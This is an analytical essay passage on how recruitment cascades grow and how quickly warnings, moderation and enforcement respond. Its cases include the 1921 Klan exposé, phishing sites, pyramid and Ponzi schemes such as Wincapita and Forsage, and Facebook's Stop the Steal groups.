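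Wu, Fu and colleagues (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *The impact of awareness on epidemic spreading in networks* for networks in which a few people have very many contacts. They compared people who react to infections among their own contacts, to how many contacts they have, or to the total number of infections. The first two reactions could make an outbreak less likely, but the third could not, because the total is close to zero when an outbreak starts and nobody watching it changes their behaviour. Similarly, a response with γ above zero limits how large a cascade gets but has almost no effect on whether it takes off. To stop a cascade at the start, a warning has to come from one of the potential recruit's own contacts, such as a friend who has just turned down the same recruiter.

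Well-connected people are the most likely to become super-inviters, so warning them early could lower R disproportionately. They may also be among the first to get a warning. *The impact of social ties and SARS memory on the public awareness*, which examines how people learned about the new coronavirus in late 2019, notes that information can now travel faster than a disease and that people with more online connections tend to hear of disasters sooner.

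A warning that starts late needs to spread much faster than the cascade. If it starts with one person when the cascade has N₀ members, and grows at rate w, it has reached as many people as the cascade when the cascade has

N₀^(w/(w − r)) members

If a cascade has 100 members when a warning starts and doubles every week, a warning that doubles every three and a half days catches up after more than six weeks, when the cascade has 10,000 members. A warning that doubles daily catches up after eight days, when the cascade has about 215. A newspaper or a bank can warn thousands of people at once, without waiting for the warning to spread from person to person.

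Word-of-mouth warnings also tend to stall before everyone has heard them. In the 1960s, Daryl Daley and David Kendall modelled a rumour whose spreaders give up when they find that others already know it. In a simple version, a spreader stops the first time this happens. The number of spreaders then starts to fall once half the population has heard the rumour, and the share x who never hear it satisfies

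ln x + 2(1 − x) = 0

so about 20% never do. For a warning, that fifth remains available to recruiters.

Recruiters can become discouraged too. If each approach succeeds with probability p and a recruiter gives up after k refusals, the average number of recruits is kp/(1 − p). At a success rate of 2%, R exceeds 1 only if recruiters tolerate at least 50 refusals each, which few volunteers would. Much of the effect of backlash may therefore come from making refusals more unpleasant for recruiters, even if it deters no potential recruits from joining.

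Warnings change how people respond to scams, but the effect can fade. Susanne Scheibe and colleagues tested this on past fraud victims in a field experiment published in 2014. A research assistant with telemarketing experience called them with a mock scam two or four weeks after they were warned about either that scam or a different one. Both warnings made people less likely to accept. The warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals, but it had lost some of its effect by four weeks, whereas the warning about a different scam had not. A specific warning would be less effective than this result suggests if the recruiter changed the pitch.

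If warnings fade, someone has to keep repeating them. Suppose that warned people always refuse and remember the warning for m weeks on average, and that a share w of those who are currently unwarned get a warning each week. The cascade shrinks only if

wm > R − 1

If R = 2 and people remember a warning for four weeks, the authorities would have to reach a quarter of all unwarned people every week to stop the growth. A single campaign, however well made, would only delay it.

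### How late Community Notes arrive

On X, volunteers can attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. Ordinary readers see a note only after enough other volunteers have rated it helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which covers about 30,000 notes on health posts, reports that the median time from a post to its first note is 10.4 hours and that voting takes another 7.2 hours. Volunteers never cast enough votes to settle the status of 87.9% of the notes, so the public never saw those.

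Adding the two medians gives a rough total of 18 hours, or about 44 of the half-lives that Schneider and Rizoiu cite for Twitter (now X). A note displayed that late can reduce only the slow sharing that continues after the initial surge, even if everyone who sees the note stops sharing the post.

Other users are much quicker. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examines 2.2 million comments on 1,841 posts that later received notes. A language model identified comments that used reasons or evidence to correct the post, with 91% accuracy. The first such comment appeared after a median of six minutes, while the median note was created after 9.7 hours, and 99.4% of the posts had a corrective comment before the note. For these posts, detection took minutes and nearly all of the delay came afterwards. The noted posts had significantly more fast corrective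 comments than random posts did, which makes these comments more useful as a warning. However, the study selected posts that volunteers eventually corrected, and misleading posts that never received notes may have attracted fewer early comments.

Receiving a note does not seem to make users stop posting misleading content. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares users whose posts received a visible note with users whose similar posts did not, from four weeks before the note to four weeks after. The posts date from October 2022 to June 2024, and the study could have missed a small effect. A recruiter with a note under one invitation would probably post another. In the cascade, notes slightly shrink the pool of willing people but do not change the recruiting rate.

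### The exposure of the Ku Klux Klan

The most famous case in which publicity is said to have helped its target recruit is a newspaper exposé of the Ku Klux Klan. William Joseph Simmons revived this white supremacist secret society in Georgia in 1915, and it grew slowly until June 1920, when he hired two publicists, Edward Young Clarke and Elizabeth Tyler. They sent out recruiters on commission. Fry (1922), in *Congressional Inquiry Revealed Use of Klan Funds to Fatten Officers*, reports a postal inspector's testimony that the recruiter kept $4 of each new member's $10 fee and only $2 reached the Klan itself. Henry Fry was one of these recruiters until he resigned and helped expose the organisation.

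In September 1921 the *New York World* ran 21 articles on the Klan's violence and finances, and nearly two dozen other newspapers carried the series. The articles listed 152 outrages, including four lynchings. A House committee held hearings in October, at which Simmons spent three days denying everything. The *World* won a Pulitzer Prize for the series. W. E. B. Du Bois (1921) was sure that the series had succeeded, and wrote "Their power is ended" in *Ku Klux Klan* that November.

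Within three years the Klan had millions of members. The table combines Fry's account with the figures that the House Committee on Un-American Activities gave in *The Present-Day Ku Klux Klan Movement* (1967).

| Date | Members | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 1920 | 5,000 | Simmons's testimony |
| Autumn 1921 | 85,123 | The Klan's books, according to the postal inspector |
| Autumn 1921 | Almost 100,000 | Simmons's testimony |
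| Autumn 1921 | 126,000 | Clarke's claim |
| 1924 | 3 to 5 million | Later estimates |
| 1928 | 200,000 to 300,000 | Later estimates |

Klan leaders credited the exposé with their success. Scavone reports in *The Ku Klux Klan Spreads Terror In The South* that more than 200 applications for local chapters arrived immediately, some on copies of the membership form that newspapers had printed as evidence. He also quotes Simmons's boast about the hearings: "Congress made us." The historian Felix Harcourt told WNYC Studios that the Klan gained hundreds of thousands of members who had only just heard of it. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, applications reached 5,000 a day after the hearings.

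Historians who accept that there was a surge disagree about its cause. *Second Klan*, an encyclopedia article, attributes it to the hearings, which produced so little evidence that many Americans thought Congress had cleared the Klan. Kurlander, in *Born of Greed and Bigotry*, cites the historian Linda Gordon, who argues that the testimony appalled liberals but appealed to many other people. A better investigation would have hurt the Klan if the first explanation is right, but might have helped it even more if Gordon is right.

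Kneebone (2015) rejects the usual story, arguing that the series roused opposition, supplied arguments that others later used, and pushed the Klan away from vigilante violence and towards politics. VCU Libraries' *Mapping the Second Ku Klux Klan, 1915-1940*, a project his article refers readers to, describes widespread condemnation after the exposé and says that recruitment "revived in summer 1922". That wording implies a lull of several months, in a period when the other accounts describe unprecedented Klan growth.

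The membership figures give some support to Kneebone. Membership doubled about every 3.7 months as it grew from 5,000 to 100,000 in 16 months. It then doubled roughly every five to eight months as it grew from 100,000 in October 1921 to between 3 and 5 million at some point in 1924. At its earlier pace, the Klan would have passed 3 million in the spring of 1923 even without the *World*'s exposé, so the millions who joined later are not evidence that the exposé helped it grow. The slower growth doesn't show that the exposé held the Klan back either, because growth often slows as an organisation gets larger.

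A reliable membership count between October 1921 and 1924 is missing, so a short surge could have happened without showing up in these totals. If the figure of 5,000 applications a day is right, it was about eight times the rate at which members had been joining, but it counts applications rather than new members, and Klan officials had strong reasons to exaggerate. *Hatred and Profits* (Fryer and Levitt, 2007) offers a rival explanation for the growth as a whole, describing the Klan as a hugely successful pyramid scheme with a highly paid sales force. That sales force was expanding throughout the exposé and the hearings, so the effects of all three are very hard to separate. The exposé probably brought in some recruits quickly, but it probably wasn't the main reason millions joined.

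Later publicity clearly did more damage. In 1925 a court convicted D. C. Stephenson, the Klan's leader in Indiana, of murdering a woman he had raped. The House Committee on Un-American Activities concluded that the Klan lost members because of publicity about its leaders' greed and immorality. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Campaign That Sold the Klan* (2020) reports that civic groups also published membership lists and that the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, ran a successful education campaign. Internal power struggles, state laws against masks and criminal convictions hurt the Klan in the same years, so publicity did not cause all of the damage.

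The audience had changed more than the content of the coverage. In 1921 most potential members had not yet had the chance to join, while by 1925 many had joined and could be embarrassed into leaving. The *World* had also covered scandal, including a morals case against Clarke and Tyler and the fortune they were making, so the different outcomes do not show that scandal deters people and reports of violence attract them.

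Publicity may have to continue even after it starts to work. The same House committee held public hearings on a later generation of Klan groups from October 1965 to February 1966. Membership fell that winter, and the committee's chairman attributed the decline at least partly to the hearings. By the summer, membership was rising again. He blamed the recovery on riots in northern cities, but easing the response too soon would have produced much the same pattern.

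### When exposure helps

Suppose that coverage reaches M people who are not members, and that a share s of them would have joined anyway. Let d be the share of those would-be recruits whom the coverage deters, and a the share of everyone else whom it attracts. The coverage deters dsM recruits and attracts a(1 − s)M, so it reduces recruitment only if

ds > a(1 − s)

If coverage reaches two million people, 1% of whom would have joined anyway, and deters half of those 20,000, it prevents 10,000 people from joining. But it increases recruitment overall if it attracts more than about 0.5% of the other 1.98 million. Exposing a little-known group to a national audience is therefore risky even when almost every reader is disgusted, because so few of them would have joined anyway. The risk falls as the group becomes better known, since more of the people who might join would have heard of it without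 the coverage.

Coverage can also affect people who have already joined. If it brings in A new members at once but reduces the growth rate of a group of N members from r to r′, the group is smaller than it would otherwise have been after a time

ln(1 + A/N) / (r − r′)

If press coverage immediately doubled the size of a group that had been doubling weekly, but halved its growth rate, the group would after two weeks be no larger than it would have been without the coverage, and from then on it would be smaller. Both sides of the argument about the *World* could therefore be right, if its coverage brought a rush of applications followed by slower growth. Coverage has a further benefit if it prompts a platform or a court to take action that removes members. Congress investigated the Klan in 1921 but took no action, so the Klan gained publicity and faced no consequences from the investigation.

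*The Oxygen of Amplification* (Phillips, 2018) draws on interviews with 50 people who know the news media well to examine coverage of trolls, conspiracy theorists and white nationalists around the 2016 US election. All the reporters acknowledged that coverage could amplify the people it criticised, but many were just as worried about staying silent, which can leave extremists unchallenged or let a less careful reporter tell the story first. Phillips thinks the volume of coverage, even when critical, gave the far right visibility and legitimacy it would not otherwise have had. She bases this on the interviews and her own reading of the coverage, and does not estimate how many people joined any group as a result.

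The Black press had the same argument in the 1920s, Blow recalls in *Charles M. Blow on when the media gives a platform to hate*. Some favoured giving the Klan no publicity, a policy then known as "dignified silence".

Phillips's main test is whether a story has reached a tipping point, meaning that it has spread beyond the community it concerns. This fits the condition above, because s is larger once outsiders have heard of a group. But if the group is a cascade, it keeps growing while the reporter waits, and one that doubles weekly grows sixteenfold in four weeks. A reporter who finds a small group could prevent some of this growth by telling the platform that hosts it, or the people it is targeting, before telling a national audience.

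Coverage is more likely to deter people from joining when it reaches those whom recruiters are already approaching, such as the members of one church, campus or online forum. There, s may be 20% instead of 1%, and coverage that deterred half the would-be recruits would backfire only if it attracted more than an eighth of everyone else. National coverage is more likely to attract recruits, because it reaches sympathisers in places where recruiters have not been. The effect also depends on whether readers trust the source. Simmons told Congress that a Jew owned or controlled the *World*. The claim was false, since Ralph Pulitzer was Episcopalian, but it gave people who shared Simmons's prejudices a reason to disbelieve the articles. They would have found it harder to dismiss a former member or a local minister.

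The form of the coverage can also affect whether it helps or hurts recruitment. The newspapers that printed the Klan's application form saved readers the trouble of finding a recruiter, and a live link or the name of a chat group would do the same today. Phillips advises reporters to put the people who were harmed first and not to give the attackers room to justify themselves. She also recommends stating how many people took part instead of writing vaguely about "trolls" or "the alt-right". The number keeps readers from mistaking a group of 40 for a mass movement, but it could give recruiters social proof if the group has 40,000 members and is still growing.

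## Scams: victims, recruits and the time to shutdown

Investigators can time frauds more precisely than political movements, because web addresses and money transfers leave dated records. Most scams are not recruitment cascades, because their victims don't recruit anyone. A thief who emails people a link to a fake bank page gains victims in proportion to the number of emails he sends. In a pyramid scheme, the victims recruit more victims. Fake pages now tend to disappear within hours, while some schemes whose victims recruit others have lasted for years.

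### Phishing sites and their replacements

Phishing lures people to a fake page to steal their passwords or card details. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) timed phishing attacks from start to finish. They could do this because many phishing pages load logos and other files from the website they imitate, which lets the imitated company see in its own logs who is visiting the fakes. One heavily targeted financial company recorded 4.8 million such visits by people it recognised between October 2018 and September 2019.

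The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it about nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach full effect. About 63% of victims had already visited by the time of detection, so warnings at the moment of detection would have spared only the other 37%. Victims' reports could not have led to much earlier detection, because the first one arrived an average of 9.6 hours after the campaign's first email.

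Stealing the money took longer. About 7% of the visitors whom the company recognised later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average five days after visiting the fake page. In that time the company could still prevent the theft by securing the visitor's account, and the project protected tens of thousands of accounts.

The figures above come from one brand and are several years old. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses that imitated 1,654 brands. They took the addresses from a list shared by security companies, banks and internet providers, and checked each one every half hour. Half the sites were gone within 5.46 hours of being listed, but the mean survival time was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks. These times exclude any period when a site was active before it was listed.

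Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, flagged only 18.4% of the addresses. Flagging took 4.5 days on average, although the median was 5.8 hours. Lee and colleagues found that 84% of the flagged sites were already offline by then. Google did not have access to the shared list, which may explain some of the gap. The exact averages deserve some caution, because the paper reports that flagged sites lasted 56 hours and unflagged ones 36, which cannot produce its overall mean of 54 when so few sites were flagged.

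A site may disappear because it lost its host or domain name, or because the criminals took it down themselves, so short lives do not mean that the defenders are winning. The criminals also replace sites quickly. In one campaign aimed at Instagram users, the attackers changed the address behind their links nine times in 24 hours. When Oest and colleagues reported large attacks by hand, the attackers had moved to another address on the same domain or server by the time the warnings appeared.

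When attacks were grouped by domain, the average campaign lasted 13.6 days, about 15 times as long as the average attack. The largest campaign ran for 259 days and drew more than 145,000 recognised visits. The top tenth of campaigns accounted for 89% of victims, so the lifetime of a typical site is a poor guide to the attacks that do most of the damage.

Suppose, for illustration, that each site lasts five and a half hours and the operator needs half an hour to replace it. Victims can then reach a working site 92% of the time. If defenders halve the life of each site, this share falls only to 85%, but the operator has to set up about seven sites a day instead of four. In this case, faster removal mainly raises the criminals' costs, and it will do little if replacement is cheap.

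Lee and colleagues also conclude that sites survive longer by changing their appearance. Sites that changed more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with under two hours for those that changed once. But the researchers checked sites only every half hour, so a site had to stay up for about two days before they could record 100 changes. The longer-lived sites may simply have had more time to change.

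### Why pyramid schemes run out of recruits

If each participant in a pyramid scheme needs three recruits to earn back the joining fee, at least two thirds must lose money, because there are always fewer recruits than participants. In practice even more lose money, because a few early members recruit far more than three people each.

In the 1970s a Connecticut court dealt with a scheme that sold dealerships in a "Golden Book of Values" and paid dealers to recruit more dealers. The statistician Joseph Gastwirth modelled this kind of scheme by assuming that each newcomer is equally likely to have joined through any existing member. Smythe, in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives his 1977 result: in a large scheme, the expected share of participants who recruit at least r people is

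2^(−r)

Half therefore recruit nobody, and only one in eight recruits three or more.

The reason is that so many people join late. Someone who joins when the scheme has reached a fraction θ of its final size can expect ln(1/θ) recruits (derived here from the same assumption), or about 0.69 for each doubling still to come. Half of all members join during the last doubling and can expect fewer than 0.69. A person who joins exactly halfway has about a 15% chance of recruiting two or more people and a 3% chance of three or more, which agrees with the figures Smythe quotes for the 135th of 270 dealers. Gastwirth and Bhattacharya (1984) stress this dependence on the time of entry in *Two Probability Models of Pyramid or Chain Letter Schemes*, which reviews models developed for lawyers prosecuting such schemes.

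The formula does not depend on the scheme's size. If members need three recruits to break even, 87.5% of them lose money whether the scheme stops at 1,000 people or at a million. A promoter who blames the authorities for members' losses is wrong, at least in this model, because letting the scheme continue would have rescued some members only by adding a larger number of new members who lost money.

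A scheme called Forsage allows an unusually good check of the model because all its transactions are public. It runs as a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that takes payments and passes them on automatically. *Forsage* (Kell, Yousaf and colleagues, 2021) found that just over 88% of users had lost money by January 2021, a year after the scheme's launch. In one of its two payment systems, a member needed three recruits to recover the cost of each level, and the model predicts that 87.5% of members lose money under that rule. The closeness of the match must be partly luck, because the model leaves out transaction fees, purchases of further levels and earnings from teammates' recruiting.

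### Promised returns and collapse

A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls the payments profit. Investors don't have to recruit anyone, but many schemes reward those who do. A Ponzi scheme has to keep growing to keep paying the returns it has promised, whereas a pyramid scheme that runs out of recruits owes its last members nothing.

Assume that everyone deposits the same sum once, that the scheme pays each investor a fraction i of that sum every day, and that membership grows at rate r. The payments so far then add up to a fraction i/r of all deposits, so growth has to be faster than the promised return. At 1% a day, the scheme must double at least every 69 days, and at 10% a day at least every week. If growth suddenly stops, the cash that remains will last for

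1/i − 1/r

days. A scheme that had been doubling weekly could continue for about 90 days after its last recruit if it paid 1% a day, for ten days if it paid 5%, and not at all if it paid 10%. (The formula is derived here and assumes that the operator has stolen nothing yet, so real schemes should fail sooner.)

Online schemes tend to fail sooner when they promise more. Moore, Han and Clayton (2012), in *The Postmodern Ponzi Scheme*, tracked 1,576 "high-yield investment programs", websites that offered absurd rates of interest, in one case 440% in ten minutes. From November 2010 to August 2011, they made almost daily visits to nine other websites that list such schemes and record whether they are still paying. The median scheme lasted 28 days, but one in four lasted more than three months and one in ten more than ten months. Schemes with lower interest or longer minimum terms tended to last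 longer, although many modest ones also failed quickly because they could not attract enough money.

These are times to collapse, and there is little sign that enforcement did much to cause the collapses. An operator leaves when the next round of interest payments would cost more than the scheme is likely to bring in, and he can vanish without facing bankruptcy. The schemes were always public, since the listing sites advertised them.

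Many of the investors probably also knew that they were joining a fraud. Moore and colleagues call the schemes postmodern because they believe that experienced investors recognise the fraud and hope to get out before it collapses. Such investors would learn nothing from a warning that the scheme is a fraud. They also have a reason to mislead others, because their profits depend on new deposits. On four listing sites, users gave schemes an average rating of 60% a week before collapse, while the sites' own rating averaged 22%. A regulator who waited for users to complain would have seen mostly praise until the payments stopped.

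Two digital payment services dominated the market, with 83% of schemes accepting one and 70% the other. Cutting off both would have disrupted most of the schemes at once, including those no investigator had yet looked at, although operators could have switched to one of the 20 or so other services in use.

### Wincapita

The Finnish scheme Wincapita comes closer to a pure recruitment cascade, because people could join only if a member who knew them personally invited them. Rantala (2017), in *Keeping Up with the Ponzis*, reconstructed the scheme from more than 53,000 pages of police documents. Wincapita presented itself as a private club that profited first from sports betting and later from currency trading. Members received €200 for each person they recruited and 20% of that person's supposed profits. The rules forbade members to mention the club on websites, in forums or in mass emails.

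Wincapita started in September 2003. Four years later, in its first media coverage, a television journalist suggested that it might be a Ponzi scheme, but people kept joining. It ended in March 2008, when its operator, Hannu Kailajärvi, took down the website and fled the country. By then, more than 10,000 people had invested over €104 million. The police then opened one of the largest investigations in Finnish history and caught him in Sweden nine months later.

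Rantala does not give yearly membership figures, so calculating a doubling time requires assuming how many people the scheme started with. The table assumes steady growth to 10,000 members over 54 months.

| Members at the start | Doubling time | Doublings between the broadcast and the end | Share of members who joined after the broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 months | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10 | 5.4 months | 1.1 | 54% |
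| 100 | 8.1 months | 0.7 | 40% |

The delay in doublings is a minimum, because the journalist must have heard of the scheme before the broadcast and no authority had stopped it when Kailajärvi left. Even with this small delay, if growth was steady, between 40% and 64% of the investors joined after a warning on national television. Members could not withdraw anything for six months, so these investors never had a chance to find out whether the club would pay them.

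The dates also give a very rough estimate of the per-member detection rate, δ. On the same assumptions, Wincapita had between 3,600 and 6,000 members at the time of the broadcast. If that was about the average size at which such a scheme attracts a journalist, δ was between 0.5 and 1.6 per million members per day, hundreds of times lower than the one in a thousand used in earlier examples. This is close to the leak rate that Grimes estimated for the FBI laboratory. An estimate from a single case could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and somebody may have alerted the authorities earlier without any public result. But members who believe they are getting rich, and who earn more by keeping a club's rules, have little reason to expose it. The people who refused to join were friends, relatives and colleagues of whoever had asked them, which may have kept many of them quiet too.

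Recruitment may have continued after the broadcast because people trusted the person who invited them more than a journalist's suspicions. Rantala found that people invested an extra amount equal to 6 to 12% of their annual income when the person who had invited them earned more than they did. Rantala's 2016 draft of a companion study reports that the number of people each member invited roughly followed a power law, with most inviting few or none and a handful inviting a great many. The published version, Rantala (2019), *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?*, concludes that this structure helped the scheme grow and survive. Investigators could have slowed the scheme more by identifying the few most active recruiters early than by reaching many ordinary members.

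Finland required Wincapita investors who had withdrawn more than they put in to pay the difference to the state, even if they had acted in good faith. This came too late to slow Wincapita, but it could discourage people from knowingly joining the next scheme in the hope of leaving early. Recovering profits works only where the authorities can trace payments, which is partly why the operators of high-yield schemes avoided ordinary banks.

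### A scheme that nobody can easily switch off

Forsage grew much faster than Wincapita. It launched on 31 January 2020, and in May 2021 Kell and colleagues described a community of hundreds of thousands of users. If that means at least 200,000, membership doubled every four weeks on average from a single founder, or every six weeks from a starting group of 100. Growth was probably faster in the early months, because it is unlikely to have been steady throughout.

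Forsage should have been easy to detect, because every payment was public from the first day and it was at one point the second most active contract on Ethereum. Its promoters cited the published code as proof of honesty, but a professional research engineer needed weeks of concentrated work to establish how the payments flowed. At the rate Forsage was growing, the analysis alone could take most of one doubling time.

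The authorities cannot easily dismantle a smart contract, because it runs on a network that no one company controls. But most newcomers reached Forsage through an ordinary website, which showed them how to buy cryptocurrency and join. Blocking the site might have cut recruitment sharply, even with the contract intact. By May 2021 the operators had launched a nearly identical contract on a second blockchain and were working on a third, to prepare for trouble or at least to expand. Authorities who responded slowly would have had to deal with several contracts instead of one.

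### Mules and paid tasks

Some frauds recruit helpers as well as victims. A money mule lets criminals move stolen money through their bank account. In a task scam, scammers offer small payments for trivial online jobs, often through a messaging app, and then ask the worker to deposit money to earn more. Either kind of fraud can grow as a cascade only if the mules or workers recruit others.

The right response depends on how many others each mule recruits. If the average is 0.5, ending the referrals would only halve the network, and the bank would still have to find the criminals' own adverts. If the average is 1.5, adverts hardly matter after the start, and closing accounts stops the growth only if it prevents more than a third of the recruiting.

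Mass removals of scam accounts are hard to judge for the same reason. A platform that removes a million accounts in a year may have caught each one within an hour or left each one active for months. The total could also rise because criminals are opening replacements faster. Comparing removal with recruitment requires the age of each account at removal, the number of people it had recruited by then and the time its owner took to return. TikTok takes an average of 54 days to remove fraud. That is less than half the doubling time of a scheme that grew like Wincapita from a single founder, but long enough for one that grew like Forsage to double about twice.

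### Prosecuted schemes and the ones that are missing

Ponzi schemes that reach an American court have usually been running for years. *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) examines 376 Ponzi and pyramid schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. When the SEC first went to court, the schemes had lasted a median of 3.1 years and a mean of 4.3 years. The median number of investors was only 150. A scheme that grew from one investor to 150 in 3.1 years would double about every five months, so its number of investors would double little more than twice even during a year-long investigation.

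How a scheme found its victims affected how long it lasted. Those that used mass media or a website were about 40% shorter than otherwise similar schemes, while those that spread through family, religion or other shared ties lasted longer. This is what one would expect if strangers notice and report a public offer sooner than friends report a private one. Schemes that paid people to bring in investors raised about 60% more money, though the statistical model behind that figure explains less than 2% of the variation in money raised. (Both percentages are converted here from the published regression coefficients.)

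Some schemes were already failing by the date the SEC filed its case. More schemes in the sample ended during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 than at any other time, many of them probably because investors wanted their money back. Bernard Madoff's scheme collapsed that way, and he confessed. A scheme can also survive long after someone first suspects it. The SEC suspected as early as 1997 that the banker Allen Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme but did not sue him until 2009, a response delay of about twelve years.

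| Type of scam | Period measured | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing attacks on one brand, 2018–19 | First to last victim visit | Not given | 21 hours |
| Phishing sites, all brands | Listing to disappearance | 5.5 hours | 54 hours |
| Online high-yield schemes, 2010–11 | First listing to collapse | 28 days | Not given |
| Schemes prosecuted by the SEC, 1988–2012 | Start to first court filing | 3.1 years | 4.3 years |

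Selection explains part of the gap between the last two rows. A scheme that collapses after 28 days is usually gone before a regulator can build a case, so the SEC's sample leaves out most of the short ones, which makes prosecuted schemes look longer-lived than the average scheme. The sample also leaves out schemes that nobody has caught, which has the opposite effect because some of them may have run for decades, as Deason and colleagues acknowledge.

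The other samples have similar gaps. Lee and colleagues' data omit phishing sites that never reached the shared list. Of the 1,576 high-yield schemes, 981 appeared on only one of the nine listing sites, which suggests that many others appeared on none, although some of the 981 were probably unmatched duplicates. A scheme that forbids its members to advertise, as Wincapita did, is especially likely to be missing. If such schemes also grow the largest before anyone notices them, the published times overstate how quickly defenders respond to the largest cascades.

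## Extremist networks: growth, removal and return

Facebook removed the main Stop the Steal group 23 hours after its creation, when it had about 360,000 members. Many of the frauds described above ran for years, but extremists who recruit openly on a large platform are easy to find. Their supporters often come back, though, and replacements for the Stop the Steal group appeared almost at once. The effect of a takedown depends on how many supporters return and how long they stay before they are removed again.

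### The first 23 hours of Stop the Steal

Kylie Jane Kremer, a former Tea Party activist, created the Stop the Steal Facebook group at 3 p.m. Eastern time on 4 November 2020, the day after the election. According to a New York Times timeline carried by the NZ Herald, hundreds of people joined in the first hour, membership passed 320,000 in under 22 hours, and Facebook removed the group at 2 p.m. on 5 November. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Facebook Removes Pro-Trump Group Urging 'Boots On The Ground'* puts the final count at more than 360,000. Facebook's internal report dates the first Stop the Steal group to election night, so it may refer to an earlier group.

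The average doubling time, calculated from a final count of 360,000, depends on how many members the group had at the start.

| Assumed early size | Doublings before removal | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 member at 3 p.m. | 18.5 | 1.2 hours |
| 100 members at 3 p.m. | 11.8 | 1.9 hours |
| 500 members at 4 p.m. | 9.5 | 2.3 hours |

Growth had slowed by the end. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that more than 25,000 people joined between noon and 1 p.m. on the second day. If the group kept that pace until its final count, it had about 310,000 members at noon and was then doubling about every nine hours. At the earlier rate of doubling every 2.3 hours, it would have gained more than 100,000 members in that hour.

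Reuters reported 1,000 new members every ten seconds, a rate that would have produced the entire membership in about an hour. The New York Times reported 100 every ten seconds at one point, or 36,000 an hour, which fits the other counts better.

The group may have been running out of people willing to join, or its administrators may have been unable to admit new members fast enough. BuzzFeed News reports that Kremer and her mother Amy later said more than a million people had been waiting to join. If so, the membership count understated demand, but the Kremers made the claim while complaining about the ban at rallies.

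The group grew through publicity as well as through its recruits. Donald Trump had already posted that his opponents were trying to steal the election. On the second morning, Amy Kremer and the activist Jack Posobiec promoted the group on Twitter, while the political operative Ali Alexander promoted the movement to his 140,000 followers. Activity in the group rose from roughly one post a minute to 36. The doubling times above therefore overstate how fast the group could have grown through recruits alone.

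Moderators had flagged posts for possible calls to violence, and journalists had called Facebook about the group. The company's executives were discussing removal by mid-morning on the second day. If mid-morning means 10 a.m., they took about four hours to decide and act. At 25,000 new members an hour, about 100,000 would have joined in that time, more than a quarter of the final membership. Kremer said members had already organised events in dozens of cities.

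### Super-inviters and limits on invitations

According to the internal report that BuzzFeed News published, 67% of people who joined the Stop the Steal groups had been invited. The groups therefore had about three members for each person who joined uninvited, compared with about five in the Save Darfur group and MIT's balloon hunt.

Just 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations, or 100 times as many each as the average inviter. The largest group had 137 super-inviters, each with at least 500 invitees. Of these, 88 were administrators of other Stop the Steal groups, and 125 had probably disguised where they lived. A BuzzFeed News article attributes 67% of the group's members to these 137 people, but in the report's text, 67% is the share of joins that came through invitations from all inviters.

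Blocking the super-inviters would have reduced recruitment, though perhaps not enough to end a cascade. If their invitations succeeded as often as other people's, blocking all of them would have cut recruitment by invitation by 30%, which ends a cascade only if R is below about 1.43. Their invitations may well have succeeded less often, because 73% of the super-inviters had most of their friend requests rejected.

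They might have been more useful for recognising the network. When dozens of people who send many invitations to one group also run similar groups, the groups are probably connected, even if each has broken few rules. Half of the people who had invited more than 100 others had also recently interacted with another such inviter. Facebook's staff made these connections only afterwards.

It is less clear how far a few organisers drove the movement. A congressional staff memo published by Just Security (2023) cites internal Facebook research that a small core of coordinated individuals spread it. In the internal report, Facebook staff found coordination hard to establish across hundreds of groups and pages, because ordinary users had adopted the slogan and were promoting it themselves. Both findings fit a cascade in which a few people do much of the inviting and many others do the rest.

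Facebook once allowed up to 2,250 group invitations a day. Some employees wanted a lower limit, according to Fox Business' *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. The company capped invitations at 100 per person per day after super-inviters rapidly built groups opposed to pandemic quarantines. The later limit of 30 additions an hour applied only when people added friends of less than three days to certain groups less than a week old.

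Michigan Public describes the later limit as a cut in the daily cap from 100 invitations to 30. But an hourly limit of 30 lets someone reach a daily cap of 100 in less than three and a half hours. A thousand members each sending 100 could still send 100,000 invitations in a day. Some members of the main group complained of reaching a limit, so the caps had some effect.

The figures for super-inviters are hard to reconcile with the cap of 100 invitations a day. At that rate, inviting 500 people takes five days, but Kremer's group lasted only 23 hours. Either the largest group in Facebook's analysis was a different one that lasted longer, or some people found a way around the cap.

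### Replacement groups

Kremer's group prepared for a Facebook ban by directing new members to a website where they could sign up for emails, according to Mother Jones' *A Massive “Stop the Count” Facebook Group Has Ties to Republican Operatives* (2020). Administrators of other rule-breaking groups regularly created spare groups and encouraged members to join them in advance.

Media Matters, an organisation that monitors right-wing media, found 34 other Facebook groups that organisers had created or renamed on 4 or 5 November. These gained at least 50,000 members in about a day. Snopes' *Was a ‘Stop The Steal’ Facebook Group Renamed ‘Gay Communists for Socialism’?* (2020) reports that another group, created on 5 November, passed 64,000 members within 24 hours. Its new name, "Gay Communists for Socialism", suggests that whoever controlled the group opposed the movement, so its membership is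 poor evidence of a successful comeback.

Two months later, on 8 January, BuzzFeed News found 66 active Stop the Steal groups. The largest had 14,000 members, far fewer than the original group, so Facebook had kept supporters from rebuilding it in one place. When Facebook banned the phrase "Stop the Steal" that month, Media Matters counted at least 70 groups, 46 of them private.

The size of the largest group does not show whether the movement as a whole had shrunk. If all 66 groups had been that large, they would have had 924,000 members between them. The true total was probably far lower, and many people may have belonged to more than one group.

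Facebook judged each group separately, so a group that replaced a removed one could recruit until it had broken enough rules itself. Individual posts and comments often broke no rules, and staff could not combine the violations of Stop the Steal and Storm the Capitol groups because the company had classified the two differently. Inconsistent records also made it hard to tell which organisers had returned after a ban.

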